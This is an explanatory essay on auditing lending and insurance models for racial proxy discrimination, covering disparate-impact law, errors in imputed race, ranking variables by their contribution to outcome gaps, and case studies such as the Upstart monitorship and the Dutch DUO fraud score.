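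Fagan's example also shows how hard it may be to find a substitute that isn't a proxy. He imagines that a customer's history of military service predicts default perfectly and is unrelated to marital status. He concedes in a footnote that such a discovery is unlikely, but in his example it is impossible. If divorced people always default and nobody else does, any variable that predicts default perfectly also identifies divorced people perfectly. Likewise, if racial groups default at different rates, even a perfect prediction of default will correlate with race. Some association with race may therefore be unavoidable in an accurate model, so a demand for the weakest proxy power needs some limit on how long the lender must search. Fagan would leave the search mainly to plaintiffs, provided they get data for testing. A lender could then keep its model until someone produced a better one, which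 is workable but favors lenders whose critics have little money.

### What an outcome leaves out

An outcome disparity gives an auditor a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which variable caused it or whether the lender can justify it. The two invented lenders have the same refusal rates but need different remedies. The first could replace zip code with data on family wealth, while the second would need to know why southerners of every race default more often.

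The comparison is also harder when the outcome really does differ by race. In New York, 16% of released Black defendants missed court, compared with 10% of white ones, so even a fairly accurate model would probably give Black defendants a higher average risk. An auditor who objected to every gap would have to reject that model. Black defendants might still have missed court more often because they lived farther away or had less flexible jobs, and an auditor would overlook that possibility by accepting any gap that matched the data.

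American law also requires plaintiffs to show more than a disparity. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), which confirmed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, the Supreme Court held that such a claim fails unless the plaintiff identifies a policy of the defendant's that caused the disparity. As Gillis observes, a case that starts with outcomes therefore soon turns to inputs, because the court must ask which inputs created the disparity and whether they serve a legitimate business purpose.

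Gillis thinks this search for causes is out of date, since machine learning relies on correlations. Her objection is stronger for questions about what causes default than for questions about what causes a model's decisions. A lender may not know whether using a particular phone causes people to default, but an auditor can still test whether the phone variable causes the model to refuse them.

Equal outcomes can also hide unequal treatment. Datta and colleagues imagined a bank whose outcomes were equal even though it refused the Black applicants who most wanted a loan.

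### The employment commission's overall-result policy

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, used to look first at the overall result of an employer's hiring process. It adopted this policy with three other federal agencies in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978). The agencies generally treated it as evidence of adverse impact if an employer selected members of one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. They examined each part of the hiring process if the process as a whole failed this test, but usually not if it passed. One exception was for requirements that courts had already found unrelated to similar jobs.

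By this standard, the invented lender, which approves 11% of Black applicants and 82% of white ones, would fail badly if it were an employer. A company whose process passed could keep any number of correlates of race without explaining them. That made the policy a practical answer to the generality problem, although it was written for tests and interviews, not models with 1,000 inputs.

The Supreme Court limited the policy in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut required employees to pass a written test for promotion to supervisor. About 54% of the Black candidates passed, compared with about 80% of the white candidates, but the state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. Four Black employees who had failed the test sued. The Court held that the overall promotion rates were no defense, because the law protects individual employees and other people's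 promotions didn't help the four whom the test had excluded.

The case suggests how a similar audit of a model could go wrong. If one input wrongly excludes some Black applicants while another raises the scores of others, the two effects can cancel out in the average. The excluded applicants still have a complaint, but only examining the inputs would uncover it.

### How imputed race can hide or create a disparity

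An outcome audit also requires everyone's race, which American law generally bars lenders from collecting outside mortgages. A widely used method of imputing it from surname and address is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to race r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s)P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s)P(g | r′),

where the sum runs over all races r′. Suppose an applicant's surname is equally likely to belong to a Black or a white person. In the invented population, 89% of Black applicants but only 18% of white ones live in the southern zip code. If this applicant lives there, BISG gives an 83% probability that the applicant is Black.

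*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, published in March 2026, examines audits that assign each person a race in this way and use the labels in a regression. Some people in each labeled group belong to a different group, so the group's measured result mixes the results of several groups. When the labeling errors are otherwise unrelated to the outcome, this mixing tends to shrink the measured disparity.

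A method for inferring race can be highly accurate and still understate a gap in outcomes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people belong to a minority, and the method correctly labels 30 of them, misses the other 20, and wrongly labels 20 members of the majority as minority. It labels 96% of the people correctly, but only 60% of those it labels as minority belong to the minority. A true gap of 10 percentage points in refusals would then appear as about 5.8 points.

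Errors can also exaggerate a disparity when they depend on something that affects the decision. Suppose an auditor labels every southerner Black and every northerner white. The invented lender refuses all southerners and no northerners, so the auditor will report refusal rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points instead of the true 71.

The same labels can make an audit report a racial disparity where there is none overall. Suppose another lender with the same applicants refuses 10% of all northerners, 20% of Black southerners and 60% of white southerners. It refuses about 19% of each racial group. But the auditor will compare the 28% refusal rate for southerners with the 10% rate for northerners and report an 18-point disadvantage for Black applicants, while missing the much harsher treatment of white southerners.

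Studies of real loans have found that using imputed race can either increase or reduce the measured racial disparity. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* cites two mortgage studies in which disparities looked larger with BISG than with borrowers' self-reported race. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, by Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, found that errors in imputed race reduced the measured disparity in small business loan approvals by 43%. The reduction was greater for traditional lenders than for online ones, so imputed race could also mislead a regulator about which lenders to investigate.

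The March 2026 paper tested the problem by linking North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car insurance premiums for their zip codes. The errors in imputed race varied with a zip code's racial makeup and its social and economic conditions. They were also correlated with the part of the premiums that the control variables didn't explain, so adding controls doesn't necessarily solve the problem. An auditor therefore can't assume that imputed race gives a cautious estimate. Checking the method against self-reported race for some of the same customers would at least show the direction of the error.

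### Disparate-impact law in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law, which made outcomes important to American companies. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to give this enforcement low priority. The EEOC then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money. The CFPB did the same to its consumer credit regulation in an April 2026 rule. Gillis had suggested that the CFPB measure disparities, but the agency has now rejected the legal theory that gave it the clearest reason to do so.

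These steps did not repeal the underlying statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities* still applies to housing, including mortgages. Workers, tenants and borrowers can bring disparate impact cases themselves. The law is less certain for other consumer credit, because the lending statute doesn't expressly mention disparate impact and the CFPB's change is now in court.

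In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states responded with *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argued that disparate-impact liability remains lawful and enforceable, and that no presidential order or agency rule can change a law passed by Congress. They said they would continue to enforce their states' civil rights laws, and recommended data collection as one way for organizations to check that their practices are fair. The guidance creates no new rights or duties, and the attorneys general openly oppose the administration's policy. Still, a company operating in California, New York or Illinois can't assume that the federal retreat makes it safe to ignore outcomes.

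The EEOC's overall-result policy hardly matters now in federal enforcement, because it governed which disparate-impact cases the agencies would pursue, and the commission has stopped pursuing them. Since *Teal*, the policy hasn't protected employers from workers' own lawsuits either. Under the 1991 law, a worker must normally identify the particular practice that caused the disparity, but may challenge the whole decision process if its parts can't be separated for analysis. A worker could argue that this exception covers a model whose inputs interact in complicated ways. If a court agreed, the worker could begin the case with the overall result alone, though the employer could still defend the model as necessary for the job.

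## Choosing which attributes to examine

An auditor can't investigate all 1,000 inputs to a model, and nearly all of them correlate with race. Tschantz suggests starting either with the variables that have the most capacity or with those that also meet other conditions for proxy discrimination. He doesn't develop either suggestion into a method, and the two can produce very different lists.

### Two ways to order the variables

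Ordering by capacity is simpler because the auditor needs each applicant's race and data but not the model. Variables such as zip code will rank near the top. But this order doesn't reflect how the model uses the variables. A lender's model might barely use zip code while relying heavily on a variable that differs only slightly between racial groups.

To follow the second suggestion, the auditor has to choose among the other six elements that Tschantz identified. Two of them can't be used to rank variables, because whether the model leaves out race and whether its predictions differ by race are facts about the whole model, the same for every variable. Influence does vary between variables, but nearly every variable may have a little of it, so Tschantz suggests ranking variables by how much the model uses them. This ranking has the opposite weakness to one based on capacity. A variable unrelated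 to race, like the month of application in the earlier example, could come near the top even though it adds nothing to the gap between racial groups.

The most helpful element is consequential use, meaning that P's influence produces the outcome disparity. A variable usually widens the gap between two groups' average scores only if the groups differ on it and the model uses it, so measuring how much each variable contributes to the gap accounts for both capacity and influence. The last two elements concern why the model uses a variable. Testing them often requires retraining the model, so it makes sense to test them only for a shortlist of variables.

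### An invented credit score

Suppose a lender calculates a credit score by multiplying each of six variables by a weight and adding up the results. All the numbers are invented. Each variable has a standard deviation of 1 within each racial group, and a higher value always raises the score. The group difference, d, is how much higher white applicants average than Black applicants. If w is a variable's weight, the gap between the two groups' average scores is

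w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₆d₆,

and each variable contributes its own w × d. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, derived this formula for variables that an auditor has already labeled as protected attributes or proxies. The same algebra works for every input to a linear score.

| Variable | Weight | Group difference | Contribution | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
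| Zip code | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 12% |
| School | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.070 | 21% |
| Phone type | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 3% |
| Credit utilization | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.120 | 35% |
| Payment history | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 29% |
| Purchase category | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.3% |
| Total | | | 0.341 | |

(Credit utilization is the share of their credit limit that people are using, reversed here so that using less raises the score.)

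Zip code ranks first by group difference but fourth by contribution. The top three variables by contribution are credit utilization, payment history and school, which account for about 85% of the gap, compared with only 35% for the top three by group difference. If the groups are the same size, credit utilization correlates with race at about 0.15 and payment history at 0.10, so an auditor who examined only variables with correlations above 0.2 would also miss both.

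A contribution can be negative. If the score also included time with the current employer, with a weight of 0.20, and Black applicants averaged 0.5 standard deviations higher on it, this variable would shrink the gap from 0.341 to 0.241. Credit utilization would then appear to account for 50% of the gap instead of 35%, and deleting the new variable would widen the gap. An auditor should therefore rank contributions by absolute size but also report their signs.

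A lender could also make a variable look minor by splitting it up. If the weight of school were divided equally among ten nearly identical columns, each would contribute 0.007, and none would rank above phone type. Auditors therefore need to group related columns before ranking them.

### A procedure in seven steps

No single author proposes the whole procedure in the table. The closest example is the audit in Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), which covers most of the steps in a somewhat different order.

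| Step | Reason for it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the population, measures and cutoffs | Choosing them later allows almost any result | Inferred from Tschantz's warning about proxy fishing |
| 2. Measure the outcome disparity | It shows how much there is to explain | Relman Colfax and the employment commission's old policy |
| 3. Rank variables by how much of the disparity they carry | It combines capacity with influence | Inferred from Tschantz's account of consequential use and Barach's formula |
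| 4. Search for combinations and revealing pockets | The ranking can miss both | Yeom and colleagues for combinations, Sharma for pockets |
| 5. Run the omitted-variable test on a shortlist | It shows how much of a variable's weight comes from race | The test is the FTC's; Relman Colfax planned a similar one for a shortlist |
| 6. Ask what justifies the variables that remain | Statistics can't settle this | Disparate-impact law |
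| 7. Record what was not examined | Readers may otherwise assume that it passed | Inferred, though Relman Colfax did much of it |

For approvals in step 1, Relman Colfax used the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's, and treated a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to matter. For interest rates, the cutoff was a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. A disparity also had to be statistically significant. The firm said many financial institutions use these thresholds internally.

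Relman Colfax gave another reason for having a cutoff. A new model might raise the ratio for Black applicants from 68% to 88% but lower the ratio for women from 99% to 98%. If every statistically significant worsening counted, the slight loss for women could block the large gain for Black applicants. With a cutoff of 90%, the lender could adopt the new model because the ratio for women would still be above the cutoff.

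In step 2, the auditor should measure the gap without adjusting for creditworthiness. Relman Colfax points out that ordinary credit criteria often cause disparities, so adjusting for them at the start can hide the effects the auditor is looking for. If the six variables in the invented score are uncorrelated within each group, the gap is about half a standard deviation of the score, well above 0.30. A gap of zero wouldn't end the audit, because large contributions with opposite signs may have canceled out.

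### Finding contributions in more complicated models

Step 3 is easy for a linear score, but many models have no single weight for each variable. Tschantz describes an experiment that would work for any model. The auditor randomly divides many datasets into two groups and removes the information in P from one group before running the model. If predictions correlate with race in significantly fewer of those datasets, the use of P causes some of the correlation. To rank variables, an auditor could compare the size of the gap instead of counting correlations.

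The auditor could remove the information by deleting the value, marking it as missing, or replacing it with the average for all applicants, and each method may give a different answer. In the invented score, giving everyone the average credit utilization would reduce the gap by exactly that variable's contribution, from 0.341 to 0.221.

The auditor also has to decide whether to retrain the model. Without retraining, the experiment measures how the existing model uses P, while with retraining it measures what the learning method would do if P were unavailable. Suppose credit utilization and payment history correlate at 0.5, and ignore correlations with other variables. A model retrained without credit utilization would add 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the weight on payment history, so the gap would fall by 0.08 instead of 0.12. The 0.12 figure is better for explaining the present gap, and the 0.08 figure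 is better for predicting the effect of deleting credit utilization.

Variables that greatly affect a few people can also rank low, which is one reason for step 4. Suppose a seventh variable takes a full point off the score of anyone with a rare trait, and that 2% of Black applicants and no white applicants have it. The variable would add only 0.02 to the average gap and rank fifth, below zip code. Yet each person with the trait would lose nearly three times the whole original gap. A search for revealing pockets would easily find this variable. The auditor needs a separate search for combinations, since several variables with small contributions may reveal race together.

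### Why a large contribution is not a verdict

The omitted-variable test in step 5 can greatly change the audit's findings. Suppose the two groups are the same size, the six variables are uncorrelated within each group, and race has an effect of about 0.22 on the outcome the score predicts, perhaps because of family wealth. The table shows what happens when the auditor adds race to the model.

| Variable | Weight without race | Weight with race | Share of weight lost | Part of the gap due to the lost weight |
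|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zip code | 0.050 | 0.018 | 64% | 0.026 |
| School | 0.100 | 0.072 | 28% | 0.020 |
| Phone type | 0.020 | 0 | 100% | 0.010 |
| Credit utilization | 0.400 | 0.388 | 3% | 0.004 |
| Payment history | 0.500 | 0.492 | 2% | 0.002 |
| Purchase category | 0.010 | 0.006 | 40% | 0.0004 |

Credit utilization accounts for more of the gap than any other variable, but it keeps 97% of its weight. It predicts repayment almost as well among people of the same race, so by this test it is hardly a proxy. Zip code accounts for only 12% of the gap but loses nearly two-thirds of its weight. In total, the lost weights account for about 18% of the gap.

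An auditor who tested only the three largest contributors would have missed zip code, which has the largest proxy effect of the six. So the shortlist should include the variables with the largest group differences as well as those with the largest contributions. Testing all of them takes almost no extra work for a linear model, because one regression that includes race gives all the new weights. If a model takes days to retrain, the auditor may have to choose which of them to test.

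Variables that remain after the test still need a justification. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* notes that lenders routinely use income, credit scores and debt, although all three correlate with race, and suggests that the law permits this because they strongly predict repayment. Payment history would probably be easy to defend on the same ground. But under disparate-impact law, a good reason isn't always enough, because the lender must also consider whether another model would meet its needs with less harm to the group. Auditors can use the size of each variable's contribution to see where a better alternative would make the most difference.

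A small contribution to the gap doesn't show that a variable is acceptable either. Relman Colfax treats close proxies as a disparate treatment issue, and disparate treatment can be unlawful even if the model produces no disparity. Phone type accounts for only 3% of the gap, but all of its weight comes from race, so the lender would have little reason to keep it.

The record in step 7 should cover groups of people and stages of the process as well as variables. At Upstart, Relman Colfax didn't test for disparities affecting Native American or multiracial applicants, because imputed race was too unreliable for those groups. It also left out marketing, loan servicing and applicants who failed the partner banks' own minimum requirements. Without those details, a reader might assume the results covered everything Upstart did.

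### Red, yellow and green lists

The lenders in *The Fair Lending Model* first sort their models by risk and look most closely at those that most directly affect customers, such as models that approve loans or set prices. Many then review the variables by judgment, asking whether each seems "intuitively related to credit worthiness", and check statistically for strong correlations with race or another protected attribute. Variables on a red list are banned, those on a yellow list need more analysis, and those on a green list have a clear and defensible relationship to credit. The lenders mostly don't rank variables by contribution.

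Applied to the invented score, this system would probably put zip code on the red list, school and phone type on the yellow list, and credit utilization and payment history on the green list. The two green variables account for about 65% of the gap. Putting them on the green list may be reasonable, since what they predict largely justifies their use. But a lender that relied only on this system would never check whether it could measure either of them in a less harmful way.

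Many lenders test the outcomes of their highest-risk models separately. But one lawyer's firm often skipped statistical tests for models that used ordinary credit data, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change. Another institution compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate and considered a model low-risk if it didn't make the difference worse. This method treats the historical gap as the baseline, so the lender has no reason to look for variables that reproduce it.

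Lenders who find a disparity most often respond with drop-one analysis, in which they remove one variable, retrain the model, measure the gap again, and repeat for each variable. This resembles step 3, but it fails when variables duplicate one another, because the retrained model shifts weight to those that remain. If the model split the weight of school between two identical columns, the analysis would show that neither mattered, although together they accounted for 21% of the gap. One engineer called drop-one "an old school method" that no longer works. A few firms instead train thousands of models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best.

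The way lenders divide the work can also keep the results from the people who could use them. Many lenders prevent the staff who build a model from seeing data on race, to avoid any suggestion that they used it. Some also withhold the disparity test results. One engineer described modelers being told to change a model without learning what had caused the problem. A list of contributions would help modelers without revealing any applicant's race, though a cautious legal department might still object.

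These accounts don't represent the whole industry because the researchers interviewed nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators. Practices have also probably changed since federal policy changed. The interviews can't show how often a color-coded list puts a harmful variable in the wrong category.

### The Upstart audit

The dispute over Upstart began with one kind of variable, education data. In 2020, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center warned that Upstart's use of this data could disadvantage communities of color, including students at historically Black colleges. Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' median income instead. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group had the same average as other colleges. Upstart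 and the two organizations then appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

Relman Colfax screened every input, not just those about education. It didn't rule out any variable on intuition alone. At this stage it worked largely with generic labels instead of the variables' real names, which made it harder to flag a variable because its name sounded suspicious.

The firm first trained models to predict each borrower's imputed race from all of Upstart's inputs. It measured their success with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's guesses that are right with the share of a group's members it correctly identifies. Random guesses based on the size of each group scored 0.434. The two models scored 0.495 and 0.480, which Relman Colfax considered too small an improvement to matter.

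The firm then measured how well each variable predicted race, using a measure called information value with a cutoff of 0.3. No variable reached 0.1. If any had exceeded the cutoff, the firm would have retrained Upstart's model separately on white and non-white borrowers, with and without the flagged variables. A variable that improved neither model would probably have been useful in the original model because it correlated with race. This test is similar to the omitted-variable test but doesn't require adding race to the model.

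No variable passed the first test for race, so the second was never run. Testing in this order would have missed any variable that revealed only a little about race but owed all of its usefulness to that link, however many there were. Errors in imputed race could also have made the inputs look less revealing than they were. Relman Colfax acknowledged that it couldn't see the new variables that a machine learning model creates internally by combining inputs, so it couldn't rule out proxies among them.

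Upstart's data provided some evidence that a weak signal of race was spread across many inputs. Many of the variables nearly duplicated one another, so the firm condensed them into uncorrelated components. It had to remove about 200 of the components that best predicted race before the rest predicted it no better than random guessing.

The same procedure gave a different result for age. In its third report, published in 2022, Relman Colfax found that random guesses about whether a borrower was 62 or older scored 0.062, while a model using Upstart's inputs scored 0.557. Several variables exceeded the cutoff, including the year of a borrower's most recent degree. This time the firm ran the second test, training separate models on older and younger borrowers. The flagged variables improved at least one of these models, so they weren't useful solely as proxies for age. The firm still recommended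 limiting how much the graduation year could reveal about age. Lenders often do this by capping a variable, for example by treating every account older than ten years as ten years old.

None of this explained why Upstart approved Black applicants at a lower rate. Relman Colfax therefore searched for whole models with different combinations of variables and settings. If the existing model's predictions were exactly right, the most promising alternative would have increased the number of accepted loans by 3.7% and reduced the partner lenders' expected profit by about 3.6%. It also narrowed the approval gap for Black and Hispanic applicants. Upstart had already updated its model, so Relman Colfax recommended using the search method on future versions instead.

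Upstart had accepted nearly all of Relman Colfax's recommendations by the time of the final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). The exception was a rule for deciding when a fairer model is accurate enough. Relman Colfax wanted to accept any model whose accuracy fell within the range of uncertainty around the existing model's accuracy. Upstart argued that this would sacrifice too much accuracy. Relman Colfax replied that if a fairer model must match the existing one exactly, lenders "may rarely if ever" adopt one. An audit can find the source of a disparity and still change nothing if the lender decides that every alternative loses too much accuracy.

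### Colorado insurers and Dutch students

Colorado chose which data to examine by their source rather than by how strongly they correlate with race. According to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023), the Colorado Division of Insurance proposed testing rules in September 2023 under a 2021 state law on unfair discrimination by insurers. The draft covered "external consumer data and information sources", such as purchasing habits, as well as algorithms and predictive models. It defined a method of estimating race and ethnicity from first names, surnames and addresses.

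With this approach, auditors don't have to decide in advance which variables are proxies. It also directs attention to newer kinds of data, whose connection to insurance risk may be less obvious. But where a variable comes from doesn't necessarily indicate how much it contributes to a disparity, and traditional application questions can contribute too.

So far the rules have produced no findings to compare with Upstart's. In *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*, the Colorado Division of Insurance responded to life insurers who asked how to describe their testing in reports due on 1 December 2024, when it hadn't yet adopted any testing rules. It extended its separate governance rule, which requires insurers to document how they oversee external data and the models that use them, to car and health insurers from 15 October 2025, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands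 AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025). But ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that life, car and health insurers don't have to describe their quantitative tests until the regulator adopts standards for those tests.

Choosing which variables to examine was much easier in a Dutch case. The Dutch education agency, DUO, pays larger grants to students who live away from their parents. Between 2012 and 2023, it used a risk score to help decide whom to check for fraud. The score used only three characteristics: type of education, age, and distance from the parents' address. With three inputs, an auditor can examine each one and every combination.

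Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit, studied the system using records of more than 250,000 students. It found disparities between students of Dutch origin and those with a non-European migration background, although the score didn't use origin. In 2024 the government apologized for indirect discrimination. Algorithm Audit also tried a method for cases where data on origin are unavailable. A program grouped students with similar characteristics and searched for groups with unusually high risk scores. People then had to judge whether those groups indicated discrimination. The method can suggest which groups an auditor should examine, but it can't establish a racial or ethnic disparity by itself.

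### Auditors with limited access

Some auditors can submit applications to a system and see the results but can't inspect or retrain the model. If the score is linear, they can still recover its weights by submitting a baseline application and then changing one variable at a time. An auditor would need seven queries to recover all six weights in the invented score. The auditor would still need data on real applicants to learn how much the racial groups differ on each variable.

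Changing one variable at a time works less well when variables interact. A model might penalize a certain phone type only in certain zip codes, and an auditor whose baseline application came from elsewhere would never see the penalty. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible, since 30 yes/no variables can be combined in more than a billion ways. An auditor with this kind of access also can't retrain the model with race included or see information the company adds from its own files.

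Barach's method is designed for this situation and needs just two queries per decision. The auditor scores an applicant, resets the protected attributes and their proxies to the values of a privileged group, and scores the applicant again. If the decision changes, the method flags it. Reviewers can also order cases by the size of the change in score.

On the Adult census data, ranking decisions by the size of this change had an AUC of 0.963 for identifying those that would flip, compared with 0.672 for flagging people by group membership. Reviewing the top 5% of decisions would catch 55% of the applicants whom the protected attributes had harmed. But the method's own two queries define which applicants count as harmed, so while these figures show that it sorts such cases efficiently, they don't show that it would find discrimination the auditor hadn't thought to look for.

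Barach acknowledges that the test misses proxies the auditor didn't list. Suppose an auditor of the invented score listed zip code, school and phone type. The method would attribute 35% of the gap to proxies and treat the other 65% as merit. Adding credit utilization to the list would raise the proxies' share to 70% without any change to the model. Barach also found that, in practice, correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gaps substantially but didn't bring them within the legal standard, because the variables labeled as merit also correlated with the protected attributes.

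A preset list is still useful for checking known risks quickly and repeatedly. An auditor can make it less arbitrary by adding a random sample of the unlisted variables to each audit. If some of these account for large parts of the gap, the list needs revising.

### How an auditor could accuse or clear any variable

The invented score has four different "worst" variables, depending on how the auditor ranks them:

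- Zip code has the largest group difference.
- Credit utilization carries the largest share of the gap.
- Payment history has the largest weight.
- Phone type loses the largest share of its weight when race is added.

School doesn't come first in any of these rankings, so a lender that wanted to keep it could choose any of them and correctly point out that another variable was worse. A critic who wanted to remove payment history could call it both a correlate of race and the most influential input, which would be true but misleading.

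Fixing the measures in advance prevents an auditor from choosing among results, but whoever chooses the measures may know roughly what results each will produce. Publishing all four rankings would make a selective choice easier to spot. Having a second auditor apply the same written procedure to the same data would also help, as would hiding the variables' names during the first screening, which Relman Colfax mostly did.

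Regulators have similar discretion. Several people interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* said that the lack of detailed rules had let their firms try better methods, while others said it had let theirs do the minimum. One engineer said that many institutions mainly want "a credible performance" of searching for fairer models. The interviewees also said that lenders tested more because they expected examiners to ask about it than because they feared lawsuits. That incentive can disappear quickly. Before the CFPB formally changed its lending rule, it announced in a memo that it would no longer pursue redlining or bias cases based solely on statistical evidence.
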